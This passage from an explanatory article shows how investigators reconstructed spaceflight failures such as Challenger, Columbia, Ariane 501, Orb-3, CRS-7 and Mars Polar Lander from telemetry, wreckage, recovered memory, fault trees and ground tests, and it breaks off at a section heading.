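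Phone videos are good enough for this, although they need more work than film from a fixed camera. If a phone's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 65 degrees, each pixel covers about 0.034 degrees, or 60 metres at a distance of 100 kilometres, so an analyst can follow separate bright pieces. The hard part is working out where the phone was pointing, because an error of one degree shifts a piece's calculated position by 1.7 kilometres at that distance. Landmarks help. According to SpaceX's report, at 1 minute 42 seconds in one video "the debris cloud is observed transiting behind the cruise ship". Analysts who know where the ship was can use it to work out the camera's direction.

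The videos also have to be matched in time. If two phones' clocks differ by one second, a fragment still travelling at 5 kilometres a second will have moved 5 kilometres between frames with the same timestamp. Analysts can correct for this by aligning the videos on an event visible in both, such as a piece splitting in two.

The FAA heavily redacted the report and, according to Vogell and Philip, refused to release information showing where debris fell. SpaceX had said that any surviving pieces would have landed in the designated hazard area, but the day after the accident the FAA was still trying to confirm reports of property damage on Turks and Caicos. The videos may have helped SpaceX and the FAA determine whether debris fell outside that area, but the public can't tell from the redacted report. The location matters because an earlier ProPublica investigation found that Starship explosions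 in 2025 twice dropped flaming debris over busy air routes.

### Searching for the pieces

A search for wreckage usually begins with engineers calculating where different kinds of pieces would fall, based on the rocket's last known position and speed. A dense, compact piece such as a pump loses speed slowly and lands far along the flight path, while a light panel slows down quickly and drifts with the wind. Searchers record where they find each piece, partly because the positions can help engineers work out the order in which the vehicle came apart. If two similar pieces land far apart, the one nearer the launch site probably came off first. Columbia's investigators worked with a debris trail across Texas.

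Such a calculation narrowed the search for the first-stage engine from the eighth flight of Japan's H-II, an older rocket than the H3. The rocket took off on 15 November 1999, and the engine, an LE-7, suddenly stopped about four minutes later. The rocket fell into the north-western Pacific, where the water was about 3,000 metres deep. According to Watanabe and Momma (2003), Japan's space agency at the time calculated that the engine lay in a rectangle 3.3 kilometres wide and 26 kilometres long. The engine was about 3.4 metres high and 1.8 metres across, so on its side it would have covered roughly one part in 14 million of that area.

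The Japan Marine Science and Technology Center searched for the LE-7 engine over three cruises, beginning by mapping the sea floor with an echo sounder. At a depth of 3,000 metres, a sonar beam one degree wide covers a patch about 50 metres across, which is fine for mapping slopes but far too coarse to pick out an engine. Finding something that small requires bringing sonar or cameras close to the bottom. The team found the engine and raised it in January 2000.

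### What broken metal can show

The break was in the inducer, a small rotor that raises the pressure of the fuel before it enters the main pump. One of its three titanium blades had broken off near the root. Investigators concluded from the fracture surface that a fatigue crack had started at a cutting mark only 15 micrometres deep, about a fifth of the width of a human hair. Such a crack grows a little each time the load repeats.

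A fatigue crack like this often leaves fine curved ridges as it advances. The ridges spread out from the starting point like ripples, so a specialist with a microscope can trace them back. Metal that breaks in a single overload has a rougher surface and often a raised lip at the edge, where the last of the metal sheared.

A mark that small can destroy an engine because cracks speed up as they grow. Engineers describe the severity of a crack by its stress intensity, which for a given shape depends on the stress and the depth:

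stress intensity ∝ stress × √(crack depth)

When a crack deepens a hundredfold under the same stress, from 15 micrometres to 1.5 millimetres, its stress intensity rises tenfold. In many metals, the growth with each load rises with roughly the cube of the stress intensity, so the deeper crack grows about a thousand times as far per load. A blade can therefore spend most of its life with a crack too small to notice and then fail quickly.

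Telemetry could show that the LE-7 had stopped, but by searching for the wreckage, Japan's engineers found which part had cracked and where the crack began. A fracture surface shows less about the source of the repeated stress, so engineers generally need calculations and tests on similar pumps to find it.

Recovered parts can also rule out a possible cause. After the Challenger accident, investigators considered whether the explosive charges meant to destroy the external tank if it strayed off course had gone off by accident. Divers and ships recovered most of the charges, and none had exploded. When engineers re-examined old X-rays of the tank, they also found a flaw that inspectors had missed. The flawed piece was among the wreckage, and the Presidential Commission reported no sign that the flaw had grown. Investigators checked both possibilities with only about 20% of the tank's structure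 recovered.

### Reading memory that survived

Some wreckage contains data. Challenger's three main engines lay in about 85 feet (26 metres) of water, and salvage crews recovered most of them on 23 February 1986, 26 days after the accident. Each engine had its own control computer, and crews recovered two of these, both badly corroded and one broken open. Technicians took them apart, washed the memory with purified water, dried it, baked it in a vacuum and read it.

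Telemetry had already confirmed that one engine had shut itself down. The salvaged memory showed that a second had started to shut down, and that the third was within 20 milliseconds of doing so when its computer stopped. This was consistent with the Presidential Commission's conclusion that all three engines had worked properly until they ran short of fuel.

Memory was even more valuable in the investigation of Ariane 501, the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, broke up and exploded. The wreckage fell over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna in French Guiana, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Searchers found both of the rocket's inertial reference systems, which measured its movement and orientation. By 14 June, ESA's *Flight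 501 failure* (1996) had reported that the recovered equipment revealed a malfunction connected with these systems.

The telemetry had pointed the same way, since it showed that the two units stopped at almost the same time, around 36.7 seconds. But the designers had set up the rocket to transmit certain details only from whichever unit failed first. The unit in control of the flight failed second, so its details were stored only in its own memory.

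Before shutting down the processor, the software wrote a description of any error to memory that keeps its contents without power, which avoided the weakness of the Ares I-X recorder. The Inquiry Board used this memory to determine exactly what had gone wrong. The software had tried to convert a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767, and the conversion failed because the value was too large. Simulations reproduced the failure, and the code was consistent with it, so the Board considered the cause established "beyond reasonable doubt".

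The Board could not tell from the memory why the conversion had no protection against large values, so it turned to documents and the engineers. The software came from the older Ariane 4. To limit the computer's workload, engineers had protected only four of seven risky values, reasoning that the other three could never get too large. Nobody had checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory. The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. Both units ran the same software, so the backup was no help. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

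### When wreckage misleads

Challenger's main engines burned through from the inside because they lost fuel. Telemetry showed the fuel pressure dropping first, at 72.564 seconds. As the hydrogen ran out, the engines had too much oxygen for the fuel that was left, which made them hot enough to burn their own metal. From the wreckage alone, the engines would have appeared to be the cause of the accident.

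The impact with the water and the sea itself added more damage. The bearings on which the engines swivelled had all failed, apparently on impact. Breaks in the crew module were typical of overload and also came from the impact. Marine life had damaged every exposed metal surface except titanium. The tank's foam insulation had burn marks from before and after the breakup, and investigators had to compare patterns across the pieces to tell them apart.

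The hardest case of this kind was the Orb-3 mission, even though its wreckage was easy to reach. On 28 October 2014, Orbital ATK launched an Antares rocket with cargo for the International Space Station. Just over 15 seconds into the flight, an engine exploded, and the rocket fell next to its launch pad on the Virginia coast. Investigators had telemetry, photographs and video as well as the engines.

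NASA's *Orb–3 Accident Investigation Report* (2015), which summarizes an independent review, found that a rotating part in the liquid oxygen pump of one AJ26 engine had shifted and rubbed against a stationary part. The friction started a fire in the oxygen, and the pump exploded. Orbital ATK's own investigation reached much the same conclusion about the proximate cause. But NASA's reviewers could not isolate a single root cause, and they listed three possible ones that could have acted alone or together.

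One possible cause was the pump's design, which made the loads on its bearings hard to control and left it vulnerable to oxygen fires. Nobody had fully tested the engine for the way Antares used it. Another possible cause was debris, because investigators found particles of titanium and silica in the engine. Forensic work established that both materials were there before the engine hit the ground. The engine landed on a beach, and silica is the main ingredient of most sand, but not all of the silica could have come from the sand. The forensic work did not establish how much of either material was there before impact. The pump's impeller had no significant damage from particles, which counts against a large amount. Investigators found no clear evidence that the debris had led to the failure.

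The third possible cause was a machining defect in the housing that held a bearing. An engine that had failed in a ground test five months earlier had a similar defect, which made the defect look like the cause. Two other housings, one from the second engine on Orb-3 and one unused spare, didn't have it. But a test engine from 1998 had a similar defect and had been through extensive ground testing without this kind of failure. The reviewers couldn't tell whether that engine was made with the defect or developed it through long use. Either way, they couldn't conclude that an engine with the defect would always fail.

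More wreckage might not have helped, because metal can burn in an oxygen fire, and the surfaces that touched first may well have been among the first to burn. Readings from inside the pump might have shown whether a bearing had drifted slowly or a particle had suddenly jammed it, but the NASA reviewers found that the engines had carried too few sensors, both in flight and in ground tests, to properly support an investigation. They recommended more sensors on future Antares flights and advised NASA not to rely on the AJ26 again without much more thorough inspection and testing, though Orbital ATK was already buying a different engine.

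## From raw data to a cause: timelines, fault trees and tests

The Orb-3 reviewers had telemetry, film and an engine they could take apart, and they still could not choose between three explanations. How far investigators get depends partly on how they work through the evidence. Most large investigations follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Preserve the data. Engineers copy every recording before anyone processes it, including stretches that the ground computers rejected as damaged.
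2. Align the clocks, so that readings, video frames and radar tracks all refer to the same time.
3. List the first abnormal readings in order, without trying to explain them yet.
4. Draw a fault tree. The loss of the vehicle goes at the top, with every event that could have produced it underneath. Each of those events gets its own list of possible causes, and so on down.
5. Rule out the branches that the evidence contradicts. Investigators call this closing a branch.
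6. Reproduce the fault on the ground.
7. State how confident they are, and which readings they still can't explain.

Engineers list the readings before explaining them because someone with a favourite theory tends to notice the readings that fit it. After NASA lost the shuttle Columbia, McCormack, Camp and Seriale-Grush's team compared the data with expected performance and with earlier flights, listed whatever looked abnormal, and left other teams to work out the causes (*Data Review and Timeline Reconstruction Report*, 2003).

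To put events in order, engineers have to correct for slow sensors as well as for errors in the time stamps. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Qualification and Interpretation of Sensor Data from STS-107* (2003) gives a time constant of up to half a second for one common type of temperature sensor on the shuttle. After one time constant, a sensor has registered about 63% of a sudden change. A pressure sensor can respond within milliseconds. If heat and pressure rise together in a failure that lasts less than a second, pressure will appear to rise first in the raw readings.

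### CRS-7: readings that fitted no theory

SpaceX lost the CRS-7 rocket about 139 seconds after liftoff, when pressure rose sharply in the upper stage's liquid oxygen tank. SpaceX's *CRS-7 Investigation Update* (2015), published three weeks later, reports that engineers spent thousands of hours matching readings from more than 3,000 channels to the millisecond to reconstruct the final 0.893 seconds of telemetry. NASA found no obvious drift or deterioration in the readings before those 0.893 seconds.

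SpaceX drew up the fault tree, which quickly narrowed the search, and NASA's reviewers checked it against their own analysis of the telemetry. If a first-stage engine had caused the accident, its thrust should have changed before the tank burst. But all nine engines ran normally, and video shows that the first stage kept thrusting for about eight seconds after gas began to escape from the second stage. The Dragon capsule also behaved normally. NASA's reviewers eventually ruled out every block of the tree except the second stage.

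Finding the fault within the second stage was harder. Ten days after the accident, Physics Today's *Explanation for SpaceX Falcon 9 failure not expected to be simple* (2015) reported that, according to Elon Musk, none of the proposed theories matched the telemetry. SpaceX was also checking whether seemingly conflicting measurements were instrument errors.

The helium readings were probably part of the difficulty. Bottles inside the oxygen tank hold high-pressure helium, which keeps the tank under pressure as the engine drains it. Thompson (2015), in *SpaceX says faulty strut led to Falcon failure*, reported that the helium pressure had returned to normal shortly before the rocket broke up. If a bottle had burst, the pressure should have fallen fast and stayed down.

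According to SpaceX, a bottle broke loose without bursting and damaged the helium plumbing, letting gas escape into the oxygen tank. Then something pinched off the flow and the helium pressure recovered, but enough gas had already escaped to over-pressurise the tank. It took only a little helium because the second-stage engine had not yet started and the tank was still full. If gas fills only a fiftieth of a tank, a given amount of extra helium raises the pressure fifty times as much as it would in an empty one.

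A loose bottle in an accelerating rocket shoots upward, because it is lighter than the liquid oxygen it displaces. The force holding it down has to match the difference:

upward pull = (mass of oxygen displaced − mass of bottle) × acceleration

The acceleration here is what an accelerometer on the rocket would read, so it equals ordinary gravity while the rocket sits on the launch pad. Suppose a 200-litre bottle has a mass of 80 kilograms, including its helium. It displaces about 228 kilograms of liquid oxygen, so on the pad it pulls upward with about 1,450 newtons (330 pounds-force). At 3.2 times gravity, the acceleration Thompson gives for the moment of failure, the pull is about 4,650 newtons (1,040 pounds-force).

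SpaceX presumably used a similar calculation to get its best-known figure. Steel struts about two feet (60 centimetres) long held the bottles in place and were certified to withstand 10,000 pounds-force. According to Scientific American's *SpaceX Rocket Explosion Likely Caused by Faulty Strut, Musk Says*, SpaceX worked out from the time of the explosion that one had broken under less than 2,000 pounds-force. The lower figure therefore depends on SpaceX having identified the right part and moment.

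### Locating a break by sound

Every Falcon 9 carried several hundred of these struts. Thompson reports that SpaceX used acoustic triangulation to identify the one that broke. Engineers calculate where a break occurred by comparing the times at which its vibrations reached different sensors.

Suppose two sensors are 4 metres apart on a straight beam, the wave travels at 5,000 metres a second, and it reaches one sensor 0.4 milliseconds before the other. In 0.4 milliseconds the wave covers 2 metres, so the break is 2 metres closer to the first sensor. The two distances have to add up to 4 metres:

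distance to the nearer sensor = (4 − 5,000 × 0.0004) ÷ 2 = 1 metre

The break is therefore 1 metre from one sensor and 3 metres from the other. If the clocks on the two channels disagree by 0.1 milliseconds, the calculated position shifts by 25 centimetres, which could lead engineers to the wrong strut.

The method also fails if the break lies outside the stretch between the sensors. A break beyond the near end gives the same difference of 0.8 milliseconds whether it is a centimetre or 10 metres away.

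Locating the source of a wave is harder in a real tank than in a beam. The wave can take several routes through walls, struts and liquid, and it travels only about a fifth as fast in liquid oxygen as in metal. In three dimensions, one pair of sensors narrows the source's location only to a curved surface, so engineers need at least four sensors and a good model of the structure. Even then, triangulation shows where a noise came from but not what caused it, since a strut could snap because something else had already gone wrong nearby.

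### Testing other explanations

NASA's reviewers looked for other events that could have burst the tank. A pipe with a narrow insulating gap around it carried liquid oxygen from the tank down through the kerosene tank to the engine. If something leaked into the gap, heat from the kerosene might boil the oxygen in the pipe and make it spurt back up like a geyser.

Calculations showed that if the leaking liquid was kerosene, too little heat would reach the oxygen to start a geyser. They could not rule one out if the liquid was oxygen, so engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center built a rig to test that case. They filled an inner tube with liquid nitrogen in place of oxygen, surrounded it with a second tube, and used a water bath made from 55-gallon (208-litre) drums in place of the warm kerosene. They planned 15 combinations of leak size and vent size, and finished testing on 27 October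 2015. More heat got through than in the kerosene case, but still not enough to start a geyser in the short time the failure lasted.

The reviewers accounted for 106 of the 115 telemetry indications but could not fully explain the other nine. This is a good match for such a violent event, in which breaking wires can produce false readings. The unexplained nine are still one reason to take seriously the reviewers' cautious description of the loose bottle and the broken strut as "credible" causes of the rupture.

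### A bad part or a bad choice of part

SpaceX and NASA agreed that the oxygen tank had ruptured, and that a broken strut had probably released the bottle that ruptured it. They disagreed about why the strut broke.

SpaceX considered a material defect the most probable cause. A strut that breaks at a fifth of its certified strength looks defective, and several thousand others had flown without trouble. Construction photographs showed no visible damage. Musk said the strut seemed to have been made incorrectly, in a way nobody could have seen from outside.

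The suspect part was the rod end, a threaded eye bolt of cast stainless steel at the end of the strut. NASA's reviewers accepted that it might have had a material defect. But they thought it equally credible that someone had damaged the rod end during manufacture or by accident later, that someone had installed the strut wrongly, or that another part of the strut had broken.

Their main technical finding was that SpaceX had made a design error. It had used an industrial-grade casting, rather than an aerospace-grade one, at liquid oxygen temperature and in a place where a break could destroy the rocket. SpaceX had disregarded the manufacturer's recommended safety factor of 4 to 1, and had neither screened the parts adequately nor properly tested them under the loads it expected in flight.

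By SpaceX's figures, a 4-to-1 rule applied to a strength of 10,000 pounds-force would still have allowed a load of 2,500 pounds-force, more than the strut was carrying when it broke. If those figures are right, the larger problem was that nobody had established how strong the castings were in flight conditions.

More telemetry would probably not have shown whether the strut's casting was flawed or was sound but unsuitable for the job, because either could snap at the same moment and produce the same readings. The fracture surface might have shown which it was, as it did for Japan's LE-7 engine, but neither SpaceX's statement nor NASA's summary mentions recovering the strut.

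If a few other struts broke far below their certified strength in tests, SpaceX's explanation would become more plausible, although the tests would not show what was wrong with the strut on CRS-7. Testing only a sample can also miss rare defects. If one strut in 3,000 is weak, engineers who test 300 have only about a 10% chance of finding a weak one. SpaceX therefore planned to test every strut before installing it.

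The dispute matters because testing each strut would be enough if an occasional bad part was to blame, but SpaceX also needed a more suitable part if the design was wrong. SpaceX stopped using these struts and planned to change suppliers. NASA considered the design error corrected before the January 2016 launch.

Neither side published much about the organisational causes that count as root causes under NASA's rules. The reviewers did not assess the management of NASA's cargo programme with SpaceX. Musk came closest to naming an organisational cause when he told reporters that the company had become "to some degree" complacent after so many successes.

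### Columbia's fault tree

Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 while returning from orbit, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident* (2003) traced the loss to the launch 16 days earlier. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds into the flight and broken a hole in the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside.

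Investigators began building a timeline within hours. Ground computers had rejected a 32-second stretch of telemetry from the end of the flight because it contained too many errors. Engineers recovered about five seconds from its beginning and two from its end. McCormack and colleagues describe how image analysts screened more than 140 videos from the public and found about 25 that clearly showed debris coming off the shuttle. After 10 February, nobody could change the timeline without a working group's approval, so every team used the same version.

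Investigators put two possible explanations for the breakup at the top of the fault tree. Either structural damage had made the shuttle impossible to control, or the control system had flown it at an angle it couldn't withstand. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Fault Tree Closure Summary* (2003) lists dozens of ways the control system could have failed, including a faulty motion sensor, bad navigation data sent from the ground and a broken wire. Investigators ruled out most of these failures because telemetry showed the guidance and control systems working properly until very late in the flight.

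The Board published a count of how many items its investigators had examined and how many they could not close.

| Part of the shuttle | Items in the fault tree | Still open when the Board reported |
|---|---|---|
| Orbiter | 234 | 17 |
| Main engines | 22 | 0 |
| Solid rocket motors | 35 | 0 |
| Rest of the solid boosters | 88 | 8 |
| External tank | 883 | 141 |
| Payload | 3 | 0 |
| Interactions between parts | 295 | 2 |
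| Total | 1,560 | 168 |

The Board rated only 10 of the 168 open items as likely contributors and 146 as unlikely. The external tank accounts for 84% of the open items, partly because NASA had neither fitted it with instruments to study its foam nor designed it for recovery. For the orbiter, investigators could often close an item by pointing to normal telemetry or an intact piece of wreckage.

Some items stayed open for lack of evidence either way. For example, heavy rain had fallen on the launch site. Experiments suggested that the foam didn't absorb much water, but investigators couldn't completely exclude the rain as a factor.

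While working through the fault tree, investigators also found a hazard that probably had nothing to do with the accident. When the boosters separate, explosive charges break a large bolt at the top of each one, and a metal cap called a bolt catcher traps half of it. In a test, one catcher failed at 44,000 pounds-force, less than the 46,000 a bolt was expected to exert. Radar had also picked up an object about the size of a catcher leaving Columbia at booster separation. The Board thought a catcher was unlikely to have hit the wing, since the shuttle's sensors would probably have registered the impact, but it recommended new tests.

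### What the recorder added to the telemetry

On 19 March, searchers near Hemphill, Texas, found a data recorder in nearly perfect condition, although it had no special protection against a crash. Engineers had equipped Columbia with many extra sensors because it was the first shuttle to fly in space, and NASA had left them in place. Harwood (2003), in *Gehman calls recorder data a 'treasure trove'*, reported that the recorder could take data from 721 sensors (the Board's report says about 800), of which about 150 weren't working. NASA was not repairing failed sensors and planned to stop using the system once most of them had failed, so investigators were lucky that so many still worked.

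Telemetry had shown the first unusual heating in the left wheel well, the compartment that holds the landing gear. This was consistent with a leak around the landing-gear door or missing heat-shield tiles. Investigators already suspected the wing's leading edge as well, because launch film suggested the foam had hit it. Spaceflight Now's *Temperature rose in wing earlier than known* (2003) placed the presumed breach near panel 6, one of the 22 reinforced-carbon panels that protect each wing's leading edge.

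Readings from the recorder's sensors near the leading edge began to look wrong much earlier. In the table, the spar is the aluminium beam just behind the panels, and times are counted from entry interface, when the shuttle descended through 400,000 feet (122 kilometres).

| Seconds after entry interface | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 270 | Strain on the spar near panel 9 departs from earlier flights | Recorder |
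| 290 | Temperature in front of the spar starts to rise abnormally | Recorder |
| 425 | Temperature behind the spar starts to rise abnormally | Recorder |
| 487 | Sensor cables on the back of the spar begin to fail | Recorder |
| 488 | Temperature of a brake line in the wheel well starts to rise | Telemetry |
| 613 | Controllers see the first troubling readings | Telemetry |
| 923 | Mission Control loses telemetry | Telemetry |
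| 970 | Recording stops | Recorder |

The first abnormal reading on the recorder came 218 seconds before the first unusual heating in the telemetry. Heat built up in front of the spar, then behind it, and then in the wheel well, so the hot air had most likely entered through the leading edge. Harold Gehman, who chaired the Board, said the data "certainly leads us away from things like tile and landing gear doors".

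Gehman also argued that the hole must have existed before re-entry, because the air at that height was still too thin to knock anything off the wing. The recorder provided further evidence, since readings from the temperature sensor in front of the spar had also risen slightly but abnormally during the launch.

Engineers needed several attempts to get the times right. Spaceflight Now first reported that the sharp rise in temperature began at 8:51:09 a.m. A day later, Harwood put the start of the heating at 8:49:09. The Board's final figure is 8:48:59, so any theory built on the first number would have placed the heating more than two minutes too late.

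### Learning from sensors as they failed

The way the sensors failed was as useful as their readings. Strain, pressure and temperature sensors in different parts of the left wing stopped working properly within about ten seconds of one another. Their cables ran together along the back of the spar, so damage to the cables was a more likely explanation than heat reaching all the sensors at once. Investigators traced each cable using engineering drawings and photographs taken before the wing was closed up, and concluded that hot air had burned through the spar behind panel 8.

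One cable in a lower bundle lasted about 25 seconds longer, which showed that the hole had spread downward. The Board calculated that the hole was at least 9 inches (23 centimetres) high by then. When the recording stopped, only two of the 169 sensor wires in the bundles investigators examined were still intact.

A failing wire can also produce a believable but false reading. Late in the flight, a sensor indicated that the left landing gear was down and locked, while others indicated that the gear was still up and its door closed. When engineers burned similar wiring on the ground, they got the same contradictory readings, so the gear had probably stayed up.

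In the Board's specialist report on the sensors, R. B. Darling, an electrical engineer at the University of Washington, warns against building a new scenario on one small change in one sensor, because hundreds of other readings might contradict it. Darling recommends testing every theory against all the sensor data together.

The report also gives reasons for caution about the burn tests. Engineers first used a blowtorch at sea level, where the air pressure is more than 29 times what it was around Columbia when its wires failed. In flight, less oxygen would have slowed the burning of the insulation, but the speed of the hot gas and the single oxygen atoms in it, which are extremely reactive, would have accelerated it. Later tests in a jet of electrically heated air came closer to flight conditions but were also done at normal pressure. The tests are therefore better evidence for how the wires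 failed than for exactly how long they took to fail.

### From the leading edge to panel 8

From the sensor data, investigators could tell only that the breach was somewhere among the panels of the left wing, so they examined the wreckage to narrow down the location. More than 25,000 people had searched for debris and recovered about 84,000 pieces, which made up 38% of the shuttle's dry weight.

Panel 8 had by far the most molten metal on its inner surface, deposited in layers. The lowest layer contained droplets of a nickel alloy from the fittings that held the panels, along with insulation that melts only above 3,200 degrees Fahrenheit (1,760 degrees Celsius). It contained no aluminium, even though aluminium melts far more easily. This order makes sense if a jet of hot air entered through panel 8 and struck the fittings and insulation before it reached the aluminium spar. On most other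 panels the metals were mixed together, as they would be if everything had melted at once after the breakup.

Where the pieces landed was consistent with this. Columbia was flying east, so pieces that came off early tended to land farther west. The westernmost tiles all came from the area just behind panels 8 and 9. Tiles are similar in size, shape and weight, so differences in how they fell can't easily explain the pattern.

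US Air Force radar had also tracked a small object near Columbia on the second day of the mission, though nobody noticed it until after the accident. Analysts compared the object's radar reflection and orbital decay with those of 31 shuttle materials and with computer models of the seals between panels. Only a fragment of a carbon panel matched. The Board did not positively identify the object, but it could have been a piece of panel 8 that drifted out of the hole when the shuttle turned.

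### Firing foam at a wing

Many NASA engineers doubted that a piece of foam weighing less than a kilogram could break a carbon panel. The foam hit hard because it slowed down so quickly. It was travelling at the shuttle's speed when it came off, but air resistance slowed it from 1,568 to about 1,022 miles an hour in less than 0.2 seconds, so the shuttle ran into it at about 545 miles (880 kilometres) an hour.

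To test whether this was enough, the Board had engineers at the Southwest Research Institute fire foam from a nitrogen gun at real carbon shuttle panels. Because spare panels were scarce, they first practised on fibreglass copies. In the first test on a real panel, they hit a panel 6 that had flown 30 times on Discovery. The impact made a 5.5-inch (14-centimetre) crack, which would probably not have let in enough hot air to destroy the wing.

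They then fired a 1.67-pound (0.76-kilogram) block of foam at panel 8 from Atlantis, which had flown 26 missions. The foam hit at 777 feet (237 metres) a second, with about 21,000 joules of energy, and made a hole about 16 by 17 inches (41 by 43 centimetres). NASA's original specification required the leading edge to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds (0.008 joules), because the designers had assumed that nothing would hit it during launch.

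The test showed that foam could have made a hole large enough to destroy Columbia, but not that it had done so on that flight. Engineers had to estimate the shape and orientation of the foam, and chose the point of impact to put the greatest load on the part they were testing. For the panel 8 test, they also rotated the block so that a whole edge would strike at once, because fibreglass tests had shown that this produced more force. The different result on panel 6 shows how much such choices mattered. Still, the test removed the main objection to an explanation that the wreckage and sensor data already strongly supported.

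A much cheaper experiment counted against one theory of why the foam came off. Some engineers suspected that air or nitrogen had liquefied in gaps beneath the foam, then boiled and blasted a piece away. Douglas Osheroff, a physicist on the Board, glued foam to a brass plate and used a tyre pump to force dyed liquid into it from below. The liquid made a thin crack to the surface and leaked out, instead of causing the violent burst Osheroff had expected. Pressure in a small gap therefore probably couldn't throw off a large piece, although pressure in a large hidden defect might. The Board concluded that the exact reason for the foam loss might never be known.

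### How independent the evidence was

The Board wrote that five lines of analysis (aerodynamics, heating, the sensor timeline, debris and imagery) had independently reached the same conclusion. They were less independent than that, because the first three all relied on measurements from Columbia's own instruments, and an error in those data could have affected more than one.

The heating analysis also assumed a location for the hole. Engineers calculated how quickly a sensor would warm up with holes of different sizes in panel 8, and got a close match with a 10-inch (25-centimetre) hole after allowing some hot air to leak around the insulation. A breach in panel 8 could therefore explain the readings, but the evidence for that panel would be stronger if they had found that holes in the neighbouring panels did not fit. They did rule out one alternative, a missing seal between panels, because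 it did not match the damage.

The aerodynamic analysis relied less on the temperature readings, since engineers calculated the forces on the shuttle from its motion. It showed growing drag on the left wing, but engineers couldn't use it to identify a particular panel. In wind-tunnel tests, removing panel 9 reproduced some of the unusual heating on the shuttle's side.

Debris and launch film were largely separate from the onboard instruments, so it is fairer to count three independent sources of evidence. They were not equally precise in pointing to panel 8, and the film by itself placed the impact only somewhere between panels 6 and 9. If every panel on both wings had been equally likely to fail, a breach unrelated to the impact would have fallen in that range about one time in eleven. The Board later narrowed the impact area to around panel 8, but it relied partly on the wreckage, so the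 narrower estimate can't count as separate confirmation.

The case for a breach in the left wing's leading edge is very strong because instrument data, wreckage and film all support it. The evidence that the breach was at panel 8 comes mostly from the wreckage, with some from the routes of the burned cables.

### More sensors and more cameras

The Board studied NASA's history, budgets and decisions because none of this evidence explained why the agency had kept flying with a tank that shed foam on more than 80% of the missions for which it had pictures. In a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduced, the Board called management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

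To get better data from later flights, the Board also recommended that NASA maintain and update the recorder's sensors on every shuttle, and redesign the system so that engineers could choose during a flight which readings to store and which to send to the ground. On Columbia, the earliest signs of trouble were recorded on tape but not sent to the ground. Sending them during re-entry would not have saved the crew, because the wing already had a hole in it, but abnormal readings from the launch might have prompted NASA to look for damage while the shuttle was in orbit.

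The Board asked for at least three useful camera views from liftoff until the boosters separated, and suggested adding cameras on ships or aircraft. It also wanted the shuttle to send down detailed pictures of the external tank after the tank separated, and of the underside of the wings' leading edges. One of the cameras covering Columbia's launch was out of focus, and on about 30% of all shuttle missions NASA had no pictures good enough to tell whether the tank had lost any foam.

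## Failures that left no data

Columbia's investigators wanted more data, but they had far more than the engineers who investigated the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander three years earlier. The lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, apparently working normally. Shortly before entering the atmosphere, it turned to face its direction of travel. This pointed its antenna away from Earth, and the signal stopped as planned. The lander should have touched down 12 minutes later and started transmitting 24 minutes after that, but controllers never received another signal from it. They also heard nothing from Deep Space 2, a pair of small probes that had travelled on the same carrier and should have buried themselves in the ground about 60 kilometres away.

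### A rule about what to pay for

Mars Polar Lander sent no telemetry during its descent because its managers had decided to save the money. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the project had to reach the surface for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an already cheap mission that had landed in 1997. To stay within that budget, managers made it a rule to spend nothing on work that did not directly help the lander reach the surface safely. Descent telemetry did not meet that test, so they left it out. Senior managers at NASA headquarters and at JPL, which ran the mission, agreed to the decision.

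JPL's review board called omitting the telemetry "a defensible project decision, but an indefensible programmatic one". NASA was planning to send spacecraft to Mars every 26 months, and the engineers working on the next lander needed to know what had gone wrong with this one. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) was harsher, calling the omission "a major mistake" and a prime example of running the Mars programme as a collection of separate projects.

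An invented example shows how the same decision can look right to a project and wrong to a programme. Suppose a lander costs $200 million and has a 30% chance of failing, and telemetry for its descent would cost $5 million. If the lander fails, the data will help engineers raise the next lander's chance of success by 10 percentage points. On average, the telemetry is then worth:

0.3 × 0.1 × $200 million = $6 million

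The programme gains $1 million overall, but the project pays $5 million for telemetry and gets nothing back. If the data would improve the next lander's chances by only 5 percentage points, perhaps because ground tests would reveal most of the same faults, the benefit falls to $3 million. Telemetry would then be worth buying only if several later landers could use the lessons.

The board recommended that if a programme wants a project to carry equipment to benefit later missions, the programme should pay for that equipment or relax the project's other requirements.

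### Seven causes still standing

The board considered 33 ways the lander could have failed. Without readings from the descent, it judged each one by how robust the design and testing looked, and by whether the relevant function had worked during the 11-month flight to Mars. It dismissed a cause as implausible only if both were reassuring. But the parachute, landing legs and descent engines were not used until the lander arrived, so the board could rate only two causes implausible. It rated 24 "plausible but unsupported" and seven plausible.

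Columbia's investigators closed 93% of the items in their fault tree for the orbiter, compared with 6% here. The comparison is rough because the two boards used different standards and divided up the possible failures differently.

The table lists the seven plausible causes, with two about the landing site combined in one row. The right-hand column is an inference from how each failure would have unfolded.

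| Plausible cause | What descent telemetry would probably have shown |
|---|---|
| A micrometeoroid had damaged the heat shield | Signal ends during entry, before the parachute opens |
| The control system could not keep the lander steady | Growing swings after the descent engines start |
| Fuel had moved between tanks and unbalanced the lander | Engines on one side working harder to keep it level |
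| A false touchdown signal stopped the engines | Thrust ends at 40 metres, and the signal about two seconds later |
| The ground was too steep, rocky or soft (two causes) | Normal descent, with trouble only at touchdown |
| The parachute or its shell came down on the lander | Normal touchdown, with the signal continuing for a time |

Engineers could have told most of these explanations apart with a few low-rate telemetry channels. They might have struggled to distinguish the two kinds of lost control, because sloshing fuel can also make a lander swing.

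Instead, NASA had to search from orbit. A camera on Mars Global Surveyor photographed more than 300 square kilometres around the landing site, but the lander would have covered only one or two of nearly 150 million pixels. Three organisations studied the images and found no conclusive sign of it. After Stanford University reported a faint radio signal, controllers sent more commands, but the signal turned out to come from the university's own receiver.

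### The fault exposed by a mistaken button press

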